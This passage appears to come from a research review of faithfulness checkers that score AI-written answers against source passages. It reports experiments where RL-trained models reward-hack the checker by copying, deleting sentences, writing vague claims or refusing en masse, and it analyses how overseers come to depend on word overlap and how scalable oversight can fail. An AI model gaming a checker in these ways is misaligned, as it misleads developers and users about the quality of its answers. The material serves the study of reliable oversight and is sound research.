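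Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to increase the reward. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. It makes the words in answers that score above average more likely and the words in those that score below average less likely.

The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. Copy share is the percentage of an answer's words that lie in copied runs. "Empty" is the percentage of supported self-written sentences that the checker would also accept with the question as its only source. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match is the percentage of short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

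| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copy share | Refusals | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
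| DPO, equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose almost to its maximum, while the answers shrank from about 74 words to 14 and became less useful. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, even though its prompt told it to answer in its own words. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means that the model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

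Answers shrank because the reward is an average over sentences. If an answer has two supported sentences and one unsupported one, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the reward from 0.67 to 1. A single copied sentence can also earn the full reward, and adding more sentences can't raise it further.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. The copy penalty reduced the reward in proportion to the copy share, by just enough to cancel the advantage of copying in the equation above. With this penalty, the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported, or the average reward could not have reached 92.0. Across all the models and question sets, nearly half of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly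 answered.

DPO learns from pairs of stored answers instead of generating new ones during training. It also increased copying, even when the two answers in every pair copied about equally. Answers with more supported sentences apparently resemble the passages in ways that matching the pairs on copying didn't remove.

Training against a checker can also make a model write vaguely instead of copying. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with plain GRPO, its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it learned to write sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released". These earned a reward of 99.8, but exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. A faithfulness reward rewards any sentence the checker accepts, so vague sentences can score as well as copied ones.

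### Would a perfect checker reward copying too?

These results don't prove that checkers rely on surface overlap, because the error rates of 1.9% and 12.2% come from people, not from a checker. Copied sentences really are supported more often, so even a perfect checker would give them higher scores on average, and the reward would rise with copying exactly as in the calculation above.

A checker that relies on overlap could strengthen the incentive to copy. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported copied sentences and 10% of supported self-written ones, and catches every real error. Starting from the human error rates, it would accept 0.981 × 0.98 = 96.1% of copied sentences and 0.878 × 0.90 = 79.0% of self-written ones. The difference would grow from 10.3 to 17.1 percentage points, and only the extra 6.8 points would come from the checker's mistakes.

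Pham and colleagues don't measure these two parts separately, but they sorted nearly 22,000 self-written sentences by similarity to the closest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. Pham and colleagues call this preference "a property of the checker" rather than of their cutoff for copying. The pattern shows the cutoff isn't responsible, but the checker may have been right to accept fewer of the less similar sentences. On RAGTruth, people also found fewer errors as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences that copied least to 0.6% in the tenth that copied most. To find out how much the checker adds, people would have to label the same sentences that it scored.

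Whether copying is a problem also depends on what users need. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) deliberately trains models to copy more. It reports that training on only 365 examples improved scores by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, a test of whether models follow the text they receive. It treats copying as sufficient evidence of faithfulness.

Copying is reasonable when users want quotations, and Pham and colleagues agree that ordinary faithfulness rewards already work for this. But 1.9% of copied sentences in RAGTruth contained errors, so copying doesn't remove the need for checking. It also doesn't help when the answer requires combining or condensing several passages. For example, the source never states the bridge's age when it closed, so a model that only copied could not give it.

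### Paying only for self-written sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called Authored-Sentence Credit, or ASC. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied.
2. The checker would not accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker accepts it from the passages.

A sentence that passes all three gets a credit that depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

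credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This gives 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.49 at p = 0.7 and 1 at p = 1. A sentence that fails any test gets 0.

ASC also changes what the training compares. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the score of its whole answer, so it reinforces a copied sentence in a good answer along with the rest. In the samples from untrained models, GRPO would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected more likely, and 75.5% of the non-empty, supported self-written ones. ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight sampled answers:

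advantage of a sentence = (its credit − average credit) / (standard deviation of the credits + a small constant)

Training makes sentences with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence has the lowest possible credit, so its advantage is negative whenever any sentence in the group earns credit. In one example, an answer contained a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported self-written one. GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, while ASC gave the self-written sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

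The researchers trained four models of three to nine billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, for a total of 20 comparisons. The next table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results, averaged over the five sets. An LLM judge that had no part in the training decided which self-written sentences were errors, and a second checker counted the supported ones. The "sentence reward" also compares individual sentences, but gives credit for any supported sentence, copied or not.

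| Training | Errors in self-written sentences | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

Across the 20 comparisons, ASC reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every comparison. Two LLM judges rated the answers about as good as the untrained models' answers, and better than those from the other training methods.

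ASC didn't always have the lowest error rate. For Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a KL penalty averaged 3.1% errors and ASC 5.4%, but the KL-trained model refused 44% of the questions. Pham and colleagues' standard ranking excludes results like this, where copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points. Among the remaining methods, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 comparisons. With a limit of ten points, it leads in only eight. A fairer summary is that in 19 of the 20 comparisons, no other method had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported self-written sentences.

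People also found an improvement, but a smaller one. They considered 33.2% of the untrained model's self-written sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after ASC, in answers by Llama-3.1-8B to 250 questions from ELI5, another of the sets. That is a reduction of about a quarter, whereas the LLM judge's figures for the same model and question set show a reduction of 38%.

A model could evade the copy test by changing a word here and there to break up copied runs, but this doesn't seem to have happened. Self-written sentences were about as similar to the passages after ASC as before, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 comparisons. But ASC still relies on the same checker to decide what is supported, so the model will learn to avoid valid paraphrases and inferences that the checker rejects.

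ASC also makes models too willing to answer. It doesn't reward refusals, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer. In those cases the LLM judge preferred the refusal. The experiments included only models with at most nine billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model.

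### When more copied examples didn't help

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, found that training a model to prefer copied text did not raise its faithfulness scores, though it should have if copying raises those scores. They trained a summariser on hospital notes, chemistry papers and biomedical papers, using two good and two bad summaries of each document. The good ones were human-written summaries or paraphrases of them, and the bad ones were versions with errors added. Training taught the model to represent the good summaries as similar to each other and different from the bad ones.

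The study compared nine ways of choosing the four summaries. One used the good summaries that copied most and the bad summaries that copied least. It raised an average of three automatic faithfulness scores by 0.131 standard deviations, compared with 0.128 for a random choice and an average of 0.133 across the nine methods. The contrast in copying therefore made little difference to the scores. The best method, with a gain of 0.179, used bad summaries that the model was likely to write and good ones that it was unlikely to write.

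This is surprising because all three scores tended to be higher for summaries that copied longer passages. Adams and colleagues suggest that the model was already more likely to write extractive summaries than reworded ones, so it had little to learn when the good examples were extractive and the bad ones were reworded.

Another possible reason is that even the good examples that copied most were probably less extractive than what the model already wrote. In their figures for the chemistry papers, the human-written summaries had an average density of 3.5, the paraphrases 3.1, and the model's own summaries 9.7. The other two collections showed the same pattern. The experiment contrasted more copying with less, but it did little to encourage more copying than before.

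It also differs from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and can learn to copy if copying raises its reward. When Adams and colleagues instead trained the model to rank model-written summaries by their similarity to a human-written one, its summaries did become more extractive. Their average density rose from 9.2 to 11.4 on the chemistry papers, even though the ranking never compared a summary with its source.

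## How can an overseer be tested for dependence on overlap, and what reduces it?

None of the experiments described so far fully separates reliance on overlap from other explanations for lower scores. HANS covers only high overlap, Rajaee and colleagues compared different sentences at each level of overlap, and Ramprasad and Wallace reworded only summaries that contained errors. A better test would include supported and unsupported claims at both high and low overlap and keep everything else as similar as possible.

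### A two-by-two test

The passage about Ostley Bridge can supply one set of four claims:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** (14 of 14 words copied) | "Engineers closed the bridge in June 1968 because divers found cracks in two piers." | "Divers closed the bridge in June 1968 because engineers found cracks in two piers." |
| **Low overlap** (3 of 14 words copied) | "Engineers shut the crossing midway through 1968 after a diving team spotted fractured supports." | "A diving team shut the crossing midway through 1968 after engineers spotted fractured supports." |

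All four claims have 14 words and describe the same event, and both false ones contain the same error. The two claims in each row use exactly the same words, so a program that only counted shared words could not tell them apart.

A full test would need hundreds of such sets. With 500 claims in each cell, the margin of error on an acceptance rate of 70% is about four percentage points either way. The procedure could be:

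1. Write a supported claim in the source's words for each passage.
2. Make a false version by rearranging or replacing words, using only words from the source.
3. Reword both claims with the same substitutions.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the labels to judge all four claims, and discard sets where the labels turn out to be wrong or disputed.
5. Run the overseer on the remaining sets with one fixed cutoff, and report the acceptance rate for each cell.

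Part of this test has a precedent in reading comprehension. Bandel and colleagues asked crowd workers to rewrite questions so that they shared more words with a passage, without changing whether the passage answered them. After six passes through the training data, ELECTRA-base correctly classified 90.5% of the answerable questions and 54.6% of the unanswerable ones. These figures cover only the rewritten questions, which correspond to the high-overlap half of the test.

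Matching for difficulty is the hardest part, because a reworded claim always takes an extra step to check. But difficulty and reliance on overlap should have different effects. If rewording only made claims harder, the overseer's verdicts should move closer to chance, so it would accept fewer supported claims and more unsupported ones. An overseer that relied on overlap would accept fewer claims of both kinds.

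However, an overseer that rejected every claim it couldn't confirm would also accept fewer of both, so people should judge the same claims under the same instructions. If their acceptance rates fall as much as the overseer's, there is little reason to think the overseer is using a shortcut.

### An invented checker

Suppose a checker has the following acceptance rates. All the figures in the table are invented.

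| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Accuracy with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | 98% | 30% | 84% |
| **Low overlap** | 70% | 8% | 81% |

Rewording lowers accuracy by only three percentage points, but the checker makes opposite errors in the two rows. At high overlap, most of its errors are accepting claims it should reject, while at low overlap, most are rejecting claims it should accept. HEUR, the measure Bandel and colleagues used, would be 28 for the first row but would not take the second into account.

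Now suppose that the model whose outputs it checks starts to paraphrase more, so that the share of high-overlap claims falls from 80% to 20% among supported and unsupported claims alike. The checker stays the same, but its overall error rates change:

false rejection rate before = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

false rejection rate after = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%

false acceptance rate before = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 8% = 25.6%

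false acceptance rate after = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 8% = 12.4%

A developer who tracked only false acceptances might conclude that the checker had become twice as good at catching errors.

What passes the checker could still become less reliable, because models make more mistakes in their own words. If the RAGTruth error rates of 1.9% for copied sentences and 12.2% for self-written ones apply to high-overlap and low-overlap claims, the unsupported share of the accepted claims is:

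at high overlap: (0.019 × 0.30) / (0.019 × 0.30 + 0.981 × 0.98) = 0.6%

at low overlap: (0.122 × 0.08) / (0.122 × 0.08 + 0.878 × 0.70) = 1.6%

If 80% of claims have high overlap, the checker accepts 90% of all claims, and 0.7% of those it accepts are unsupported. If only 20% have high overlap, it accepts 69%, and 1.3% of those are unsupported. The checker accepts fewer claims in the second case, but the share of accepted claims that are unsupported almost doubles.

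### How far researchers have tested the remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make checkers more reliable, but none of the studies discussed here applied the full two-by-two test to any of them. Most of the evidence for them comes from standard benchmarks.

| Remedy | Evidence from standard benchmarks | Evidence from reworded or low-overlap text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that needs several source sentences | Clear gains | Tests of finished checkers, with no matched checker trained without the data |
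| Training on paraphrases | Little for checkers | A gain in question answering |
| Reweighting against shortcuts | Gains on HANS, with losses on entailed pairs | Little change at low overlap |
| Splitting outputs into single claims | Gains for some checkers and losses for others | No breakdown by overlap |
| Exact quotations as evidence | Gains for a related method | Many false rejections on book summaries |

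### Training data that needs several sentences

A checker can't learn to combine evidence if one matching sentence settles every training example. *MiniCheck* describes two ways to generate harder examples. The first starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, chosen so that the fact follows only from both together.
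3. GPT-4 writes a passage that expresses all these sentences in new words but doesn't state the conclusions.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If what remains no longer supports the fact, this version becomes an unsupported example.

For the claim that the bridge was 37 years old when it closed, the two sentences could give the opening and closing dates. A passage supports the claim if it gives both dates, but not if it gives only one. The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. A program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary are still supported.

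Both methods produce pairs in which the same claim appears with two very similar passages and opposite labels, so overlap predicts the label poorly. It still provides some signal, because a passage that lacks a relevant sentence will often share slightly fewer words with the claim. Training on the generated examples also helps a checker detect missing evidence more than rearranged facts, such as the swapped roles of the divers and engineers.

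The developers trained Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 generated examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment collection. Its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 74.7%, compared with 59.9% for the same model trained only on the ANLI examples. On XSum, the figures were 74.3% and 59.4%.

Much of that improvement came from better placement of scores around the standard cutoff. With a separate cutoff for each dataset, the two versions averaged 75.1% and 69.1%, so the gain shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 6. A fixed cutoff is realistic for a developer who has no labelled data, but the smaller figure is a better estimate of how much the training helped the checker tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

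Once trained, the small checker is cheap to run. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Some of the training labels are wrong, though. When three of the researchers reviewed 80 examples, about 79% of the labels were correct, compared with 85% to 88% of their own first judgements.

Tests on reworded text give mixed results. Ramprasad and Wallace found that harmless rewrites changed the scores of a Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, while Mujahid and colleagues found the seven-billion-parameter version fairly stable except on negations. The larger version has a different base model and different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

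In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make the training examples even harder. They estimated how many linked facts a checker must combine to verify each claim. One fact was enough for 71% of the claims that MiniCheck's second method generated, but for only 43% to 51% of supported claims that language models wrote for RAGTruth.

To close this gap, they had GPT-4o turn documents into graphs of people, places and things, with a short statement for each link. A program picked a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered the whole chain. Removing one link from the document then produced an example in which the document no longer supported the claim. They also turned existing questions that require several facts into claims.

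Adding these examples to MiniCheck's training data raised the average accuracy of DeBERTa, an entailment-style model, from 74.1% to 77.2% on LLM-AggreFact. Two other base models gained about one point each. The table shows balanced accuracy on the two news datasets, with a separate cutoff for each.

| Base model | CNN/DailyMail, MiniCheck | CNN/DailyMail, FactCG | XSum, MiniCheck | XSum, FactCG |
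|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 65.4% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| DeBERTa | 63.7% | 73.8% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 70.1% | 69.8% | 74.7% | 73.8% |

The large gains are on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are long and stay close to the article's wording. On XSum, where models reword more, the average gain is less than half a point. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, we would expect this pattern if the extra data taught the checkers to combine evidence but did little to help them handle new wording.

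Lei and colleagues also tested directly whether checkers combine evidence. They took supported Wikipedia claims that need at least two source sentences and deleted a necessary sentence from each source. A checker that combined the evidence should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. The first column of figures below is calculated from their results.

| Checker | Accepted with full evidence | Share of these rejected after the deletion |
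|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 71% | 34% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 54% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 70% | 38% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78% | 37% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 46% |

Even the FactCG checkers accepted about half of the claims after necessary evidence was removed. Most of the RoBERTa version's apparent improvement comes from greater strictness. It has the best result in the last column, but it also rejected 55% of the claims when it had all the evidence. The DeBERTa version improved on both measures.

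Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern with another kind of generated data. They had a language model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, generate a question about it, answer the question from a second article, and so on, then write a claim that draws on the whole chain. Adding 25,200 such examples to the training data of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model raised its score from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, two datasets that require complex reasoning. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, which require less reasoning, the score rose only from 80.8 to 81.1.

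### Training on paraphrases

A more direct remedy is to train a checker on several wordings of each claim, all with the same label. Kryściński and colleagues included paraphrases in FactCC's training data, but these were all labelled as supported, and each stayed close to a single source sentence.

The training data should fill all four cells of the two-by-two test, so both supported and unsupported claims need paraphrases. If only the supported claims had them, a checker could learn to treat new wording as a sign of support, just as BERT learned a new shortcut from one-sided training on passive sentences.

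The closest evidence comes from question answering. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model that paraphrases questions in ways that keep the meaning but are likely to cause errors. Training Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases made its answers more reliable when the wording of a question changed, mainly because it became more consistent on questions it could already answer. Training a checker on paraphrases might similarly help with claims it already recognises in some wordings, but would probably help less with claims whose reasoning it can't follow.

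Mujahid and colleagues recommend training checkers on rewrites that preserve meaning, but didn't try it. The main risk is that some rewrites will change the meaning. Many sentences in their negated summaries seemed to contradict the originals, and a checker trained on such rewrites with unchanged labels would learn to accept contradictions. Reviewing the rewrites by hand would prevent this, but would remove much of the cost advantage of generating them.

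### Reweighting against known shortcuts

Reweighting keeps the training data as it is but changes how much each example counts. In a simple version, developers first train a weak model that can learn only the shortcut, for example because overlap is its only input. They then give each example a weight:

weight = 1 − the weak model's probability for the correct label

The MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise show how this works. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailed pairs and 261 others. A weak model that saw only the overlap would give "entailment" a probability of 2,158 / 2,419, or about 0.89. The weights are therefore about 0.11 for the entailed pairs and 0.89 for the others:

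total weight of entailed pairs = 2,158 × 0.108 = 233

total weight of other pairs = 261 × 0.892 = 233

After reweighting, full overlap no longer predicts the label. However, 2,419 examples now have a combined weight of only 466, and any mislabelled example that breaks the pattern counts about eight times as much as a normal one. The method also corrects only for shortcuts that the weak model has learned, so correcting the bias against reworded claims would require a weak model that had learned to answer "not entailed" at low overlap.

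This may help explain why the small-model method tried by Rajaee and colleagues improved BERT's results on the non-entailed half of HANS and worsened them on the entailed half, but had little effect at low overlap.

Bandel and colleagues argue that larger models and longer training can provide much of the benefit of such methods. Their reading comprehension results support the claim about model size but not the one about training length. ELECTRA-large had a HEUR of about 18, half that of ELECTRA-base, but increasing training from one pass to six changed neither score by more than 1.2 points.

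Recent checkers use a cruder form of reweighting that drops easy examples entirely. MiniCheck's training data includes 21,000 ANLI examples that earlier entailment models got wrong, and adding more of ANLI didn't help. Lei and colleagues similarly removed claims from one of their question sets if a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI already classified them correctly. Neither study measured how this filtering affects dependence on overlap.

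### Splitting outputs into single claims

*CREDENCE* (2026) describes how an entailment model can accept a three-part claim even though the evidence contradicts one part, because strong support for the other two outweighs the contradiction. Splitting the claim and checking each part separately should expose the false part.

But splitting a claim into parts can also make a checker less accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three splitting methods on claims from Wikipedia, retrieving evidence separately for each part. The table shows balanced accuracy for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and the weaker AlignScore.

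| Splitting method | Average number of parts | MiniCheck | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 80.0% | 54.8% |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 74.7% | 52.2% |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 71.1% | 56.9% |

Every method lowered MiniCheck's accuracy, while two of the three slightly raised AlignScore's. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

change in accuracy = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

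Here A is the checker's accuracy on claims of a given complexity, e is the chance of an error in retrieving evidence for the whole claim, and E is the combined chance of an error in splitting the claim and retrieving evidence for its parts. If e is 5% and E is 12%, a strong checker that is 90% accurate on whole claims and 93% accurate on parts would lose 3.7 percentage points from splitting, while a weak one that improves from 60% to 75% would gain 9 points.

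Retrieval probably accounts for much of MiniCheck's loss. In the MiniCheck paper's own test on claims from the same dataset, with fixed source documents, splitting slightly improved the Flan-T5 version, from 72.2% to 72.9%. Across all of LLM-AggreFact, splitting lowered that version's average from 74.7% to 73.3%, raised AlignScore's from 70.4% to 71.5%, and made almost no difference to GPT-4's. It also raised the cost of running GPT-4 from $107 to $212.

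Some losses come from the splitting itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an answer says that the success of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. One method turned this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which no longer identifies the aircraft or what the factor affects. Another method left the statement out. When Hu and colleagues had a language model review and correct its own splits, balanced accuracy with a GPT-4o-mini judge rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for one method on a set of ChatGPT answers, but the corrections helped much less in several other tests.

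Longer outputs can gain more from being split into parts. Hu and colleagues joined up to nine annotated sentences from chatbot answers and split the resulting texts into different numbers of parts. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.85 as the number of parts rose to nine.

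The best number of parts to split a claim into also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting, rewarding it for making the checker more confident. This improved accuracy on claims from biographies by an average of 12 percentage points over existing splitting methods. Confidence correlated closely with accuracy in their data, but a checker that was confidently wrong about reworded claims would also mislead the splitting model.

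None of these results show separately how splitting affects reworded claims, but the invented checker suggests that it could cause more of them to be wrongly rejected. Suppose a supported claim has three parts, the checker must accept all of them, and its errors on the parts are independent. At high overlap, it would accept 0.98³ = 94% of such claims. At low overlap, it would accept only 0.70³ = 34%, compared with 70% if it judged each claim whole. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so this overstates the effect. However, *DecMetrics* (2025) also notes that requiring support for every part can lead checkers to reject more supported claims.

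Several precautions can limit the damage from splitting text into parts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any part that the original claim doesn't support, which removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 parts for one method. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) keeps negations, quantities and dates when it splits an answer, and checks each part against both the full source and separate pieces of it. Comparisons between checkers should also use the same splitting method, since *Mycelium* (2026) warns that scores based on different methods are not interchangeable.

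### Requiring exact quotations

An overseer can also be required to justify each acceptance with a quotation from the source. A program then checks that the quotation appears there word for word. This check would have caught GPT-5's error when it accepted a legal citation based on a sentence that wasn't on the page. Some debate experiments, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, use a similar check.

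An exact quotation proves that the evidence exists, but not that it supports the claim. An overseer could accept the false claim that divers closed the bridge and quote the source's sentence about engineers and divers as evidence. The quotation still makes the mistake easier to spot, because a person only needs to compare two sentences.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use exact copying on the other side of the comparison. Their system, HallDetect, copies claims word for word from the output so that splitting doesn't reword or silently correct them. It then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, for a total of 31 overlapping passages, and scores each claim with an entailment model:

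score of claim = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages, which a person can inspect. Because one of the 31 passages is the whole source, the system can in principle verify a claim whose evidence is scattered. But the system flags the entire output if any claim scores zero or less, so wrongly judging that one of the 31 passages contradicts a claim can be enough to cause a false rejection.

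On three of four benchmarks, HallDetect beat other methods that run on similarly modest hardware. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare it with MiniCheck, and they couldn't measure how often its verdicts on individual claims were right, because the benchmarks label only whole outputs. They also didn't test how HallDetect responds when an output's wording changes but its facts don't.

Short quotations can leave out context that an overseer needs, which may be why GPT-4-Turbo rejected so many supported claims about books when Kim and colleagues gave it only quotations. A strict quotation rule works worst for condensed claims. The claim about the bridge's age needs two quotations and a subtraction, and a claim about a novel's style may have no single passage that proves it.

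## What does this mean for overseeing models more capable than their overseers?

The two-by-two test needs people who can tell which claims are supported. That is easy for three sentences about a bridge but much harder for a report that draws on two hundred papers. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI models on work that the supervisor could not easily do or check without help. Many of its methods use other models for part of the checking, so a systematic mistake by those models could go unnoticed.

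Concern about surface overlap leads to an argument in four steps:

1. An overseer that can't fully check a claim judges it partly by cues that it can compute.
2. Overlap with the source is one of these cues.
3. More capable models combine and infer more, so their outputs share less wording with their sources.
4. The cue therefore loses value on the outputs where oversight matters most.

The first two steps are well supported for small entailment models, many of which accepted most false claims written in the premise's own words. People may take the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues suspected this of the reviewers who preferred summaries with copied sentences. There is much less evidence about frontier judges.

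The third step is mostly an assumption. None of the researchers discussed so far measured how overlap changes with capability on a fixed task. How much a model rewords also depends on its training, and a faithfulness reward can make it copy more. A very capable model can still quote when a user asks it to. A more capable model can combine many sources in one statement, but its outputs will drift from those sources only if users and developers want such statements.

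If outputs do drift, the fourth step follows, at least for overlap as a way of deciding what to check. Suppose a model with the RAGTruth error rates (1.9% for copied sentences and 12.2% for self-written ones) copies half its sentences, and a reviewer reads only the other half:

share of errors in the sentences read = (0.5 × 12.2%) / (0.5 × 1.9% + 0.5 × 12.2%) = 87%

If the model copies only 10% of its sentences, the reviewer has to read the other 90%, which contain 98% of the errors. Overlap still predicts errors as well as before, but it saves the reviewer little work.

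A cue that loses value does harm only if the overseer keeps relying on it, and the main result should then be too many rejections of good work. Approving bad work is usually worse for safety, but a developer whose overseer rejects too much will probably lower the cutoff for approval, which lets more unsupported claims through.

### People also take longer to check reworded answers

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measures what users gain when a model rewords its sources and how much longer they take to check the result. It defines five levels by how each sentence of an answer relates to the quotations it cites. The last column shows the average number of citations per cited sentence.

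| Level | What the answer may do with the quotations | Citations per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Show them as they are, like a page of search results | 1 |
| Quoted | Join them word for word with a few linking words | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | Reword them, keeping exactly the same information | 1.33 |
| Entailed | Reword them, leave things out and draw conclusions | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | Do all this and add claims that the quotations don't support | 1.75 |

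The sentence about the bridge being 37 years old belongs to the entailed level.

For each of 480 questions, GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer and then revised it into the three more abstractive versions, so all the levels drew on the same quotations. Worledge and colleagues also tested Google Gemini and a version of GPT-4 that answered without sources, with citations that were added afterwards. Thirty-one crowd workers rated how useful the answers seemed and judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence. The study also recorded how long they took.

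As answers became more abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. (Ratings ran from 1 to 3, so the 200% presumably refers to rescaled scores.) These largest differences involve the version of GPT-4 whose citations were added afterwards. Only 43.4% of its sentences were fully supported by their citations, which is a fault in the answers rather than in the people checking them. It also averaged 3.14 citations per sentence, more than two and a half times as many as the quoted answers, so its sentences would take longer to check regardless of wording.

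Moving from quoted to paraphrased answers is a better test of the effect of wording, because the information is supposed to stay the same. Checking time rose by more than 40%, while citations per sentence rose by only 12%. Worledge and colleagues explain that a reader of an exact quotation only has to check that it isn't taken out of context. With a paraphrase, the reader also has to compare meanings.

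The more a sentence is reworded, the harder it is for people to check too, at least in effort. The experiment doesn't show that people make more mistakes on reworded sentences, because it used the crowd workers' own verdicts to determine whether a sentence was supported. Slower checking also doesn't mean that people rely on shared words to decide. But a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will check fewer reworded claims or check them less carefully.

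The ratings also give some support to the third step of the argument, since users seem to want the kind of answer that drifts from its sources. One question asked whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers gave each director's nationality and left the reader to compare them, while the entailed answer drew the conclusion and began with "No". On questions like this, which require combining facts, crowd workers rated paraphrased answers no more useful than quoted ones, but rated entailed answers much more useful. They rated only how useful an answer seemed, so a convincing wrong answer could also have scored well.

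### Checking a book in small steps

One way to help a weaker overseer is to divide a large task so that no single check is very hard. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, did this at OpenAI with versions of GPT-3 that could read only a few pages at a time:

1. A program cuts the book into sections, and the model summarises each one.
2. The program joins several of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. It also receives earlier summaries as context.
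3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.
4. People write or compare summaries for individual steps, and the model learns from their examples and choices.

In the last step, people judge a summary only against the text the model received for that step, so they don't need to have read the book. Collecting feedback on whole-book summaries from people who have read the book would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

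This procedure also splits the drift between source and output into smaller steps. Each step makes the text 5 to 10 times shorter, so three steps make it 125 to 1,000 times shorter. A reviewer only has to compare a paragraph with a few pages, not with an entire novel.

But each later summary can be faithful to its input and still be wrong about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A reviewer at the next step would see only that summary, so if the next summary mentioned a marriage proposal, the reviewer would be right to call it supported by its input.

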